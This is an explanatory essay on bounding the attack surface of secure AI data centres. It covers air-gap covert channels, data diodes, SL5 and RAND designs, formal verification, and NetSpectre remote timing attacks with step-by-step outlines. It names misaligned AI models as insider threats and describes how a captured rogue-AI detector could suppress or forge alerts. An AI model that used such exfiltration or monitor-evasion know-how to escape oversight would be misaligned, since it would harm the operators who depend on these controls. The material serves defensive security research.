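Earlier radio attacks usually needed a specialised receiver close to the target. Sun and colleagues produced a signal that ordinary equipment for LoRa, a long-range radio standard common in sensors and pet trackers, could read from up to 87.5 metres away. (The 132 metres in the table needed a software-defined radio.) Some LoRa receivers belong to third parties and forward what they receive to the internet, so the attacker may not have to visit the site. Sun and colleagues point out that rules for air-gapped networks focus on disconnecting the computers and don't yet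 cover commercial wireless devices within about 100 metres. But their signals stay below 1,000 MHz, a range that a well-sealed metal enclosure blocks very well.

SPECTER is far slower, sending 0.2 to 0.25 bits per second through a charging phone and 1 bit per second through a mouse. At those rates, a 256-bit key would take four to 21 minutes. The attacker needs administrator rights, and the phone or mouse may visibly switch on and off. Still, a defender who monitored only the data on the USB cable would miss the message.

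Light can also carry messages into an air-gapped network. *PowerHammer* (2018) describes earlier work in which security cameras with infrared lamps were used for two-way communication with such a network from hundreds of metres away. An outsider could use this link to send commands to a hostile program, but only if the program is already inside the network.

All the demonstrations in the table depend on such a program. Guri divides an attack on an air-gapped network into getting in, collecting data and getting the data out, and these channels help only with the last step. Choi and colleagues explicitly exclude the initial break-in from their paper. The malware Guri describes from real attacks mostly crossed air gaps on removable drives, while for heat, light and radio he cites research papers. After an infection from a removable drive reached a classified US military network in 2008, the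 Department of Defense banned removable flash drives from government computers.

That is reassuring if the superhuman hacker is outside, but much less so if it is an AI system that the owner is running on the machine, because then the hostile code is inside from the start. ODINI's program needed no special privileges and worked from inside a virtual machine, a software compartment that operators often use to isolate programs. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned AI models as a kind of insider threat in their draft SL5 standard, but the first version has no measures specific to such models.

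Air gaps also tend to be incomplete. Uptime Institute's *Real-time telemetry requires modern, flexible cybersecurity* (2026) reports that data centre operators often use them to isolate the networks that control their facilities, but often cross them for reporting and maintenance. Some staff carry data across on USB devices, while others use software interfaces or web portals.

### Filters, diodes and falling water

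A power cable has to go through the wall, so the defender fits a low-pass filter, which lets slow changes in the current through and blocks fast ones. Mains electricity alternates 50 or 60 times a second. MIRI's author says that a practical filter has to pass frequencies at least ten times higher than this, or it wastes a lot of power, and that commercial TEMPEST filters typically let through frequencies up to a few kilohertz. The author considers the problem technically solved for higher frequencies, but the filter can't separate a hidden message from the electricity supply at the frequencies it lets through.

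MIRI's remedy is to add random noise to the cable. Because the defender generated the noise, they can subtract it and still use a sensor to check for a hidden signal. In ordinary radios, such subtraction has removed 39 dB of noise. The author thinks the remedy could limit hidden signals to tens of bits per second on each cable. At 30 bits per second, the 64 cables in MIRI's design would together carry 1,920 bits per second. That fits within an allowance of a few kilobits per second, but a 256-bit key would leak in about a seventh of a second.

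Other channels need physical separation. Air gaps between the racks, and soft mounts under them, stop most sound that would travel through solids. Cooling water carries both sound and electrical signals, so MIRI suggests breaking the column of water by letting it fall through air into a grounded tank. The design also includes a plate of tempered glass under each rack, which shatters if somebody tunnels under the building and drills upwards. An older military practice, *red-black separation*, keeps equipment that handles secrets ("red") physically and logically apart from everything else ("black").

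The most convincing device of this kind is the *data diode*, a link that carries data in only one direction. In a typical optical version, a light source at one end shines down a fibre to a sensor at the other, and the receiving end has no light source. Even a superhuman hacker can't send a message back down that fibre, because software can't make the sensor emit light. However, the diode blocks return traffic only on its own cable. The receiver also can't report that a message arrived damaged, so the sender usually has to send data more than once.

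A diode that points inward stops secrets from leaving through it but lets hostile data in, while one that points outward does the opposite. In *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, Srinivasan and Vasu (2026) propose an inward design, on which they have applied for a patent. An AI terminal does all its computing locally and receives data by broadcast, with no return path to any external network. A data centre that answers questions from elsewhere needs a path in and a path out. Two diodes let the defender check each path separately, but together they restore two-way communication.

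### What it costs

A work-in-progress estimate from MIRI puts the parts for the whole defence at $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks. At $4 million per rack, that is about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the hardware it protects. The raw steel for the enclosure would cost under $500. Power filters probably account for much of the total, but their price is uncertain because manufacturers mostly build them by hand to order.

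The shielding estimate also covers only the cost of parts. The design needs staff around the building, probably including trained guards, and unannounced inspections in which experts sometimes take racks apart. Destroying ten racks in an inspection would cost about $40 million, more than twice the highest estimate for shielding an entire 800-rack data centre.

Ten racks may not be enough, either. If a fraction p of the racks contain hidden hardware, and an inspector always recognises it, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of n is

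P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Ten inspections have a 65% chance of finding at least one bad rack if a tenth of the racks are bad, but a chance of under 10% if one in a hundred is. Raising the chance to 95% in the second case would take about 300 inspections, which would cost $1.2 billion if the inspectors destroy every rack they inspect. Even a 10% chance of being caught might deter a state that has signed a treaty, but it probably wouldn't deter someone stealing passwords.

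The low price also depends on MIRI's kilobit allowance. The estimate is good evidence that shielding many racks is affordable, but it provides little evidence about the cost of protecting a key.

### Proposals for AI data centres

Most data centres do very little shielding or filtering. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that, outside classified settings, current standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emanations. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* adds that AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side channels, and that secret chip designs make this hard for independent researchers to check.

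Thiergart and colleagues propose the most detailed physical requirements in their draft for Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest level in a scheme that RAND published in 2024. They assume an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, which is formidable but not superhuman. The sensitive areas would have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, no windows except where safety codes require them, no wireless devices, radio shielding and dedicated power conditioning. Systems that handle the most valuable models would sit in shielded racks built to an NSA specification.

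The SL5 network has no connection to outside networks, but it can span distant buildings joined by encrypted cables, with two encryption devices from different suppliers in series. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether such long links can withstand a state attacker. They are also unsure how much the racks should weaken a signal, how strict the bandwidth cap should be, and how to isolate power and cooling that several secure areas share. A defender would need these answers, among others, to set actual limits on each channel.

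*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July draft from the US standards body NIST numbered SP 800-239, divides a data centre into zones for computing, storage, user access and management, and analyses the threats to them. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the control systems for power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to a separate initiative, so most of the physical channels fall outside the draft. A law-firm summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, quotes the draft's advice that operators need several layers of protection and "sometimes physical air-gapping". The wider framework is unfinished. For a July workshop, NIST (2026) scheduled talks on SL5, on a RAND standard for the lower level SL3 and on its own plans.

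RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) comes closest to turning the bounded-surface argument into a design for a real site. It covers sites that only run trained models, which is simpler than training them. The design splits the system into strictly separate parts, connects them with data diodes and uses *formal methods*, mathematical proofs that a component meets its specification, for the most important ones. RAND says operators could build such a site today with proven technologies. It also recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so its confidence rests more on the components than on experience with a finished site.

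RAND recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides by a RAND researcher and a consultant, shows how restricted such a site might be. The design has no networking, offers an intermittent service to users who can wait, limits what anyone may bring in and keeps as few people as possible on site. Comer and Young argue that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside". Their design closely resembles a much larger version of the satellite computer that anonymousaisafety described in 2022.

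SL5 gives up less, but its restrictions are still heavy. Staff can't write and run code interactively on the systems that hold the most valuable models, because every program first needs testing and a cryptographic signature. Two authorised people must be present at all times in the secure areas. The bandwidth cap may also make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

Fixed software is probably the most awkward of these restrictions. It stops an attacker from installing anything, but it also stops the owner from quickly fixing a newly discovered flaw. The proofs therefore have to be right before the software is installed.

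## The inputs a useful system must accept

A filter or data diode limits how data travels, but the data it lets through can still be hostile. Almost any useful computer must accept some input, so a defender who has secured every other channel still has to worry about the permitted interface. The usefulness premise of the bounded-surface argument therefore depends on how much input a system must accept to do its job.

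### Counting inputs

An ordinary network packet carries up to 1,500 bytes, or 12,000 bits, so there are 2^12,000 possible full-size packets, a number with 3,613 digits. They all arrive through the same socket and count as one channel. Even at 5 kilobits per second, a full-size packet takes only 2.4 seconds to arrive, so a rate limit does little against an attacker who has worked out in advance which one to send.

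Very small inputs are different. Suppose a controller accepts a 32-bit command, carries it out and then forgets it. There are about 4.3 billion possible commands, and a tester who tries a million a second gets through them all in 72 minutes. After that the attacker's intelligence hardly matters, because there is no untested command left to send. (This assumes that the tester can recognise a bad result and that the hardware behaves the same way every time.)

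Memory makes testing much harder. If the controller has ten operating modes, the tester has to try each command in each mode, which takes 12 hours. If the controller stores the entire previous command, the tester has to try every pair of commands.

| Input | Possibilities | Time at a million tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| One 32-bit command, no memory | 4.3 billion | 72 minutes |
| The same command in each of ten modes | 43 billion | 12 hours |
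| Two 32-bit commands in a row | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585,000 years |
| One 1,500-byte packet | about 10³⁶¹² | about 10³⁵⁹⁹ years |

These numbers overstate the problem, because a program handles most inputs the same way as many others. Testers sort inputs into *equivalence classes*, groups the program should treat alike, and try a few from each. For example, a login program should treat all wrong passwords alike.

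The programmer sunshowers (2026), in *sshole, or when are we finally going to get rid of C?*, describes a login flaw triggered by overlong passwords. On Unix-like systems, an asterisk in place of a stored password marks a locked account. One widely used software library also returned an asterisk when somebody entered a password too long for it to process. On some systems the two asterisks matched, so a stranger could log in to a locked account, possibly with full control of the machine. A tester who tried only a few wrong passwords of normal length would have missed this.

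The only reason the login program processed passwords for locked accounts was to avoid leaking information through its response time. This defence against a side channel helped make the permitted interface vulnerable.

### What the attacker can control

In the *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* thread, anonymousaisafety starts instead by asking what the attacker can control, since an attacker who controls nothing about a system can't attack it. Anyone with physical access to the machine has probably already won, so the commenter would put the computers in a guarded building. A remote attacker must then either get the machine to run the attacker's program or send it data that it mishandles.

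The commenter has little faith in software that is supposed to confine hostile programs, and expects somebody to find a side channel around it. The alternative is to run no outside code. The machine keeps its software in memory that the software can't rewrite, and the processor runs nothing else. This also removes one of Rowhammer's usual preconditions, the attacker's ability to run code on the machine.

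To protect against hostile data, network hardware in front of the machine drops unexpected traffic and limits the rate of the rest. Valid messages have a fixed size and layout, and they use *authenticated encryption*, in which the sender uses a secret key to compute a short tag for each message. The receiver discards any message whose tag is wrong. An attacker without the key who made a million guesses a second would need about 10²⁵ years to try every 128-bit tag for one message.

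The attacker can still send any of the 2^12,000 packets, but nearly all of them reach only the code that checks tags. A defender can examine that code far more closely than a whole application. The system now depends on the encryption method being sound and on the key staying secret, and the commenter would store the key in a dedicated hardware module. The receiver also has to reject repeated messages, or an attacker could record a genuine "open the valve" message and send it again later.

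### Reading hostile traffic

Authentication only helps when the legitimate senders can share a key. Critch's AI immune system has to look for rogue AIs in ordinary internet traffic, so it must read messages that the attacker wrote. Another participant in the thread asked whether anyone could build one that a significantly superhuman hacker couldn't break.

The commenter's design assumes that the attacker may capture the machines that read the traffic, and tries to limit the damage:

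1. A group of inspection machines shares the incoming traffic. If too much arrives, they drop the excess, and the owner can add more machines.
2. An inspection machine that finds something suspicious fills in a few fields, such as the sender's internet address and the reason for suspicion.
3. A separate, very simple device attached to the machine puts those fields into a fixed-format alert and sends it with authenticated encryption.
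4. A supervisor computer on a private network receives the alerts. It has no connection to the internet.
5. Each inspection machine also sends the supervisor a *heartbeat*, an authenticated message at a known rate, such as 100 times a second. If the machine crashes, the heartbeat stops and the supervisor knows.
6. A person reviews each alert before the system acts on it.

The alert device lets an attacker who captures an inspection machine put false values in an alert's fields, but not send the supervisor any other kind of message. If an alert consisted of a 32-bit internet address and an 8-bit reason, there would be about 1.1 trillion possible alerts, and a tester could try them all in 13 days. With 128-bit addresses, testing every alert would be impossible, but the supervisor could treat an address as a label to copy and display, which needs very little code.

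A captured inspection machine can still do considerable harm by accusing an innocent computer, and the commenter accepts that the human reviewer may not notice that the accusation is false. The harm could be very serious if the system responds by firing a missile.

A captured detector can also keep sending its heartbeat and never raise an alert. The commenter points out that this has the same effect as a detector failing to recognise a rogue AI, which could happen without any hacking. That is true of a single missed alert, but an uncompromised detector's mistakes are at least partly a matter of luck, while a captured one fails whenever the attacker wants. Sending the same traffic to three identical machines wouldn't help much, because a packet that captures one would probably capture all three. Three detectors with independently written software would be better, though they would cost more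 and might still share a blind spot.

Human review may also reopen the path that the alert device closed. The commenter suggests giving the reviewer a log of the suspicious traffic, recorded by the inspection machine. An attacker who had captured that machine could falsify the log. Even a genuine log contains data the attacker wrote, and the reviewer has to open it on some computer. It would be safer to record the traffic separately and display it on a machine that can't send anything to the supervisor.

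### Complexity and design

The participant who asked about the superhuman hacker argued that detecting rogue AI is hard, that hard tasks need big complex systems, and that big complex systems are hackable. In reply, anonymousaisafety said the real problem was that the attacker controls the traffic the system has to read, not the system's complexity, number of inputs or support for software updates.

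The participant then refined the argument to say that simplicity limits how hackable a system can be. A really simple system isn't hackable at all, while a complex one may or may not be, depending on its code and its inputs. To show that a complex system is hackable, somebody has to find a way for the attacker to affect it. This concedes a lot, because people who make the superhuman hacker argument often infer that a system is hackable just because it is complex. A huge climate simulation on a computer with no outside input is complex, but a remote attacker has no way to affect it.

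The participant still had a good objection about usefulness. An imprecise detector either shuts down innocent computers or lets rogue AIs through. A precise one probably needs regular improvement, and every update gives attackers another way in. If nobody updates it, its designers have to solve a very hard problem on the first try.

I think design matters more than complexity for protecting the supervisor, but design can't make detection simple. The commenter's system keeps the supervisor safe by leaving the difficult judgement to the exposed machines, so an attacker who captures enough of them defeats the alarm without attacking the supervisor.

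### Proofs that cover every input

A *machine-checked proof* can establish something about every input to a program, while a test shows what the program does with only one. Suppose a program reads a length from a packet and copies that many bytes into a 256-byte space, but first rejects any length over 256. A proof can cover all 2^12,000 packets with two cases. If the length is over 256, the program copies nothing, and if it is 256 or less, the copy fits.

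Proofs can also deal with memory. The prover looks for an *invariant*, a statement that is true when the system starts and that no single command can make false. Suppose a valve starts closed, and no command can leave it open while the tank is empty. Then no sequence of commands, however long, can do so either. A program called a proof checker verifies every step, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof.

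The best-known example is seL4, a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. Its proofs show that about 10,000 lines of code do exactly what their specification requires. In some configurations, the proofs also show that one program can't change another's data, interfere with its resources or learn its secrets without authorisation.

The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since the team completed the main proof in 2009. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including its startup code and the code that relies on assumptions about hardware. This is strong evidence that the proofs work and that attackers should look at whatever the proofs don't cover.

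seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what that is:

- The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of low-level processor instructions, on ARM chips, are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code have left the kernel in a correct initial state.
- The processor's caches and address-translation hardware work properly, and the kernel manages them correctly.
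- Devices that can write directly to memory, such as some disk controllers, don't overwrite the kernel.

The proof that secrets don't leak covers only the channels in its model, which omits timing. A memory fault like Rowhammer would also break the assumption that the hardware works correctly. A proof therefore can't replace shielding and measuring physical channels, but it can cover the enormous number of messages that a permitted interface accepts.

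*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) removes several of these assumptions for xv6, a small Unix-like operating system. Its proof covers the start-up code, the low-level instructions, address translation and devices that write directly to memory. The project took 102 days, with AI agents writing most of the proof. The proof is 1.6 million lines long, or about 240 lines for each of the kernel's 6,657 lines of code.

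They found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the existing formal model of the RISC-V processor that they based the proof on. An error in the model is more worrying, because a proof can be valid for the model but not for the real processor. Their theorem also doesn't rule out leaks between programs, and a system that never produced any output would satisfy it.

### The 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) extends this kind of work to much more software. With a partner company, Theorem, Anthropic used its AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to Anthropic, such verification used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most software projects.

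The project started from *fuzz tests*, which feed a library many varied inputs and watch for failures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for 239 of these tests, Claude proved that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed check. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not have established this. The work took a few weeks.

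The result is impressive but much narrower than "123 libraries are secure". The proofs cover only the parts of each library that the tests use, and they don't rule out wrong answers unless the tests check for them. They also assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. In some cases Claude had to fix the code first, so the proof doesn't apply to copies without the fix.

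Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on other processors and with a different version of the C standard library. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a first step towards closing that gap, a proof about one complete program on the x86 processors common in PCs and servers. The proof assumes the specific processor model in the developers' test machine and that nothing outside interferes with the program. It does not rule out a crash while the program is starting up.

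The login flaw with the two asterisks didn't crash anything, so a proof that the program never crashes would not have ruled it out. It was a *logic bug*, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Before anyone can prove that a program has no such bug, somebody has to write the rule down, for example that nobody can log in to a locked account with a password.

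Researchers have started to prove more specific rules of this kind. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, report that Google DeepMind's AI agents wrote over three million lines of proof about the core encryption in the messaging app Signal, down to individual machine instructions. Encryption code like Signal's would be the exposed part of anonymousaisafety's authenticated system. But according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proof covers a small test program for one-to-one messaging and leaves out much of Signal's library.

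Verification tools can have bugs too. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) presents a nonsensical proof that the proof assistant Lean appeared to accept. The bug was in a function for handling text, not in the logic of Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs. The seL4 project considers an error in its own proof checker very unlikely and advises people to worry about the assumptions instead.

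### A pump controller and a web server

The usefulness premise holds up well for a simple controller, such as one that runs a water pump and accepts only short, authenticated commands. Its software never changes, it runs no outside code, and a proof covers every sequence of commands. A superhuman hacker on the network would need to obtain the key, break the encryption or find a false assumption about the hardware. Someone who stole the key could send valid commands, so the designer should also prove that no command can run the pump at a dangerous speed, or fit a mechanical limit.

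A general web server's job is to accept documents, images and requests from strangers, and many servers also run their customers' programs, so an attacker controls much of the input. Proofs can remove whole classes of error from the libraries the server uses, but somebody still has to specify what the complete system should do. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that this gets harder as software gets closer to its users, because there is no mathematical formula for a good user interface. He would like people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

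For such a server, only a weaker form of the premise holds. The owner can leave the complex part exposed and put the most valuable things behind a much narrower interface. For example, a server that signs documents can keep its signing key in a separate device that accepts a document's fingerprint and returns a signature, but never releases the key. An attacker who takes over the server can't copy the key through that interface, but can get forged documents signed until somebody notices.

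## Secrets read through network response times: NetSpectre

A device that never releases its signing key can still leak it if the device's response times depend on the key. Anyone using the permitted interface can measure when each reply arrives as well as read its contents.

Brumley and Boneh, in *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical* (2003), extracted a web server's private key by timing its responses from a building about half a mile away. The server used RSA, an encryption method whose private key depends on two secret prime numbers, p and q. Anyone opening a secure connection could send the server a number to decrypt. OpenSSL, the software library that did the arithmetic, took slightly different times for numbers just below q and just above it. An attacker could therefore tell whether a guess was above or below q, and find q one binary digit at a time without seeing a decrypted message.

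They needed only half of q's 512 bits, because a known mathematical method supplies the rest. For each of those 256 bits they compared two guesses, and for each guess they timed 400 neighbouring numbers seven times:

2 × 400 × 7 × 256 = 1,433,600 queries.

This took about two hours, through three routers. Until then, the usual view was that other work on a busy server would hide such small timing differences.

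The attack also worked between two virtual machines on one computer. The key was kept in a separate virtual machine to protect it if somebody broke into the web server, but an intruder there could still work out the key by timing the answers. A narrow interface therefore protects a key only if the device behind it also keeps its response times from revealing the key, as most encryption cards of the time already did.

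### Averaging away the noise

Network delays usually vary far more than the difference the attacker wants to see, but the attacker can ask the same question again. If single measurements have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n independent measurements has a standard error of

σ / √n.

Suppose that a secret bit changes the response time by Δ = 100 nanoseconds, and that the network adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 microseconds, which is a hundred times as much. (These figures are invented.) For the difference to stand out by three standard errors, the attacker needs

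n = (3σ/Δ)² = (3 × 10,000 / 100)² = 90,000 measurements.

At 1,000 measurements a second, 90,000 measurements take a minute and a half. The figure of 90,000 assumes that the attacker already knows the normal response time precisely. An attacker who has to compare two unknown averages needs 180,000 measurements of each.

The square helps the defender too, since doubling the noise quadruples the work, but no finite amount of noise makes the work infinite.

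An attacker can do better than simple averaging by focusing on the fastest replies. Packets are often late, but they never arrive sooner than the cables and routers allow, so the fastest replies tend to contain the least noise. Morgan and Morgan's *Web Timing Attacks Made Practical* describes a "box test" that uses only the fast end of the measurements. With this kind of filtering, Crosby, Wallach and Riedi could time events to within 15 to 100 microseconds across the internet and 100 nanoseconds on a local network (*Opportunities and Limits of Remote Timing Attacks*, 2009).

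Other users' requests also add noise. The attacker wants to know how long a request would take on an idle server, but can measure only the total time, which includes time spent competing with other requests. Bozzolan, Olliaro and colleagues (2026), in *Queuing for Secrets*, timed logged-in and logged-out requests to their own copy of WordPress, a popular program for running websites. When the server was 40% busy, using 100 observations instead of 16 made the two kinds of request much easier to tell apart. When it was 70% busy, the results for the two kinds overlapped heavily even with 100 observations.

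Bozzolan and colleagues then built a mathematical model that estimates the load and corrects for it, and their attack outperformed earlier methods on popular websites. A busy server is harder to read, but heavy load isn't a reliable defence.

### Caches and speculative execution

NetSpectre gets its signal from features that make processors fast. One is the *cache*, a small memory close to the processor that holds copies of recently used data. If data arrives quickly, it was probably used recently. On one laptop chip, fetching data from main memory took 160 clock cycles (about 60 to 70 nanoseconds) longer than fetching it from the cache.

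*Speculative execution* lets a processor keep working when a program reaches a decision before the data it depends on has arrived. The processor predicts the outcome from previous ones and carries on. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results but doesn't restore the cache to its earlier state.

Spectre, a family of attacks that researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploits the traces that a processor's wrong predictions leave behind. Suppose a program holds a list of 100 public items, with a secret key somewhere after it in memory. Before reading item x, the program checks that x is on the list. After a long run of valid requests, the processor predicts that the next one will also pass. If the next request is for item 150, the processor may read part of the key and act on it before the check fails. The program never returns the key, but the cache now contains a trace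 that depends on it.

The program in this example has no bug in the ordinary sense. A machine-checked proof that it never reads past the end of the list would be valid, but only for a model of the processor that leaves out speculation. Researchers have started to extend proofs to cover speculation. *Triosecuris* (2026), for example, is a formally verified defence against attacks that send speculative execution to the wrong part of a program.

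### NetSpectre

In the first Spectre attacks, the attacker had to run code on the target, such as a script in a web page, to measure the cache. Some manufacturers therefore considered machines safe if they ran no outside code. *NetSpectre* (Schwarz, Lipp and colleagues, 2018) showed that an attacker needs no local code if the target's own software contains two suitable fragments. A *leak gadget* speculatively reads a secret bit and leaves a trace of it inside the processor. A *transmit gadget* runs faster or slower depending on that trace.

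In outline, the attack works like this:

1. The attacker sends valid requests, so that the processor predicts more of the same.
2. The attacker clears any old trace. Downloading an ordinary file from the server can be enough to push the relevant data out of the cache.
3. An invalid request makes the leak gadget touch a certain variable if the secret bit is 1, and leave it alone if the bit is 0.
4. Another request runs the transmit gadget, which uses the same variable and finishes slightly sooner if it is in the cache.

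The attacker repeats this until the noise averages out, then moves on to the next bit.

A second version leaves its trace in the processor's AVX unit instead of the cache. Many Intel processors have this unit, which does arithmetic on wide blocks of data, and half of it switches off after about a millisecond without use. On the same laptop chip, the next instruction that needed that half took 366 cycles longer. This signal is more than twice as large as the cache signal, and the attacker can reset it by waiting.

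The power state of half an arithmetic unit has no direct effect on anything outside the computer, so nobody would list it as a way out. NetSpectre is therefore a clear case of conversion. The secret still leaves through the timing of permitted traffic, which belongs on any competent list, so the attack is no evidence that the list of physical channels is endless. However, a defender who inspected only the contents of each reply would miss the leak.

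### How long a key takes

Schwarz and colleagues tested the attack on a wired local network and between two virtual machines in the same region of Google's cloud. The last column of the table shows how long it would take to read a 256-bit key at their hourly rates.

| Setting | Trace | Rate | One byte | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local network | cache | 15 bits per hour | 30 minutes | 17 hours |
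| Local network | AVX unit | 60 bits per hour | 8 minutes | 4.3 hours |
| Google cloud | cache | 1 bit per hour | 8 hours | 256 hours |
| Google cloud | AVX unit | about 3 bits per hour | 3 hours | 85 hours |

(Three hours per byte is slightly slower than 3 bits per hour and would make the last figure 96 hours.)

These results fit the square-root rule quite well. On the local network the noise had a standard deviation of 15.6 microseconds, so a cache signal of 60 to 70 nanoseconds should need roughly half a million measurements per bit. Schwarz and colleagues used a million to get reliable results. In the cloud the noise was 3.4 times as large, which requires about 11 times as many measurements, and they used 20 times as many.

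Extra load didn't protect the server in the NetSpectre tests. A moderate load even helped the attack slightly, probably because other work clears the cache and delays the bounds check, leaving more time for speculative execution.

All these rates are below the Orange Book's logging threshold of one bit every ten seconds, but an attacker could still read a key in a few hours at the fastest rate.

### Why addresses matter

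Some code can't leak the contents of memory this way but can leak the address where something is stored. Knowing that address can make a different attack work.

Operating systems place programs at random positions in memory, a defence called *address-space layout randomisation* (ASLR). To exploit a memory bug, an attacker often needs to know where a particular piece of code is, and a wrong guess will usually crash the program. Linux has about 2³⁰ possible positions, or roughly a billion. Schwarz and colleagues could find the right one remotely in about two hours. Each check ruled out half the remaining positions, so 30 checks were enough.

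The code fragment that makes this possible is also simpler, because it only has to access memory at a position the attacker chooses. Researchers had largely ignored such fragments because an attacker who can already run code on the machine can easily get around ASLR without them. A 30-bit leak might be all an attacker needs to turn a known bug into control of the machine, so a defender who judged the leak only by its size could underestimate it.

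### What the attack depends on

The NetSpectre evidence is weakest on how many real servers contain the code the attack needs. Schwarz and colleagues say that suitable fragments are common in network drivers and services, but they measured their rates on a test program they had written to contain both gadgets. The experiment therefore establishes only how fast the leak runs once the code is there.

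There are reasons not to rely on a program lacking the code fragments this attack needs. Microsoft's compiler, the tool that turns source code into a finished program, automatically protected patterns it recognised as dangerous, but it missed many others. AMD's *Efficient Symbolic Execution for Reviving Arbitrary Speculative Code Execution* describes a later technique that chains several fragments together when useful ones are scarce. A superhuman hacker would presumably be good at that. But defenders can also search for these fragments, using tools such as *Teapot* (2024), which checks finished programs without needing the source code. A small system whose software never changes also has much less code to search.

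The secret must also stay in the same place in memory for hours. Schwarz and colleagues respond that well-resourced attackers often remain active in a network for months. Staying longer doesn't help an attacker read a key that changes every hour, but the long-term key that identifies a website is a much better target.

The attack also requires a lot of traffic. At a million measurements per bit, reading a 256-bit key takes 256 million measurements. Schwarz and colleagues accept that ordinary protection against flooding would easily detect a simple version of the attack, which sends thousands of identical packets from one source. An attacker can avoid detection by slowing down, but the secret then has to stay in place for even longer. If the server accepts only ten requests a second in total, the measurements take at least 296 days. A water pump's controller could easily operate under that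 limit, unlike a busy website.

### Random delays and fixed schedules

The neatest defences stop response times from revealing the secret. Brumley and Boneh recommend *blinding*, in which the server combines the number it receives with a random one before decrypting it and removes the effect afterwards. The attacker then doesn't know which number the server is working on, and blinding reduces speed by only 2% to 10%. More generally, programmers can write *constant-time code*, whose running time doesn't depend on secret values. *DALC-CT* (2026) ranks this among the most effective defences but notes that developers often have to abandon normal coding practices. Constant-time code can also fail if the processor changes its frequency in response to the data.

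Neither method stops a leak gadget elsewhere in the same program from reading the key speculatively. To prevent this, programmers can insert *speculation barriers*, instructions that make the processor wait for the result of a check. Putting one after every check slows a program considerably, and Schwarz and colleagues found that Intel's barrier didn't stop the AVX unit from powering up. *dfence* (2026) proposes finer-grained barriers to reduce the slowdown.

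A defender who can't fix the code can try to hide the timing. One way is to add a random delay to each answer. If the delay is independent of the network noise, the variances add up:

σ²(total) = σ²(network) + σ²(added).

In the invented example, random delays with a standard deviation of 100 microseconds would raise the number of measurements 101-fold, from 90,000 to about 9.1 million. At 1,000 measurements a second, one bit would take two and a half hours instead of 90 seconds. The delays would slow the attack greatly without any user noticing, but they would not remove the signal. An attacker with better statistical methods might need fewer measurements, and Schwarz and colleagues warn that a noise level chosen today may not be enough in future.

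A server can remove the timing signal by sending its answers after a fixed delay. If every answer leaves exactly 10 milliseconds after the request arrives, whether the work took two milliseconds or nine, an attacker who averages a billion measurements will still get 10 milliseconds. Everybody has to wait as long as the slowest request takes, but the processor can work on other requests in the meantime.

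Brumley and Boneh point out that the waiting time has to be the true maximum. Rounding up to the next multiple of 10 milliseconds is not enough and can make the leak worse. If the work takes 9.99995 milliseconds for a 1 and 10.00005 for a 0, the answers go out after 10 and 20 milliseconds, which turns a difference of 100 nanoseconds into one of 10 milliseconds.

This suits the pump controller, because an engineer can find and measure its slowest command. A general web server may have no useful maximum response time, because some requests take thousands of times longer than others. The timing of the code that sends the answer also must not depend on the cache, or the 100-nanosecond difference will reappear when the answer is sent. It would probably be safest to give that job to a separate device with its own clock.

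### Remote timing in 2026

Later remote attacks deal with network noise in other ways. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the attacker sends requests together and looks at the order of the responses instead of timing them. It also cites practical website attacks that distinguish delays as small as 200 microseconds, a fairly large difference by NetSpectre's standards. Those delays come from what the web software does rather than from the state of a cache.

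Their own attack shows how much an attacker gains from running code on the target. The Cloudflare Workers service runs programs from thousands of customers inside a single process, separated only by software. The team, which included Cloudflare staff, leaked a login token from one test program to another at up to 12 bits per second. At that rate, a 256-bit key would take about 21 seconds. The earlier attack in *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021), which also ran the attacker's code on Cloudflare's system, leaked 120 bits per hour.

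Cloudflare had tried to prevent this by freezing the clock that customers' programs can read while they compute. The attacking program sent messages to an outside clock instead. The attack was fastest with a clock on the same machine, but one 1,200 km away could still resolve differences of a few hundred microseconds.

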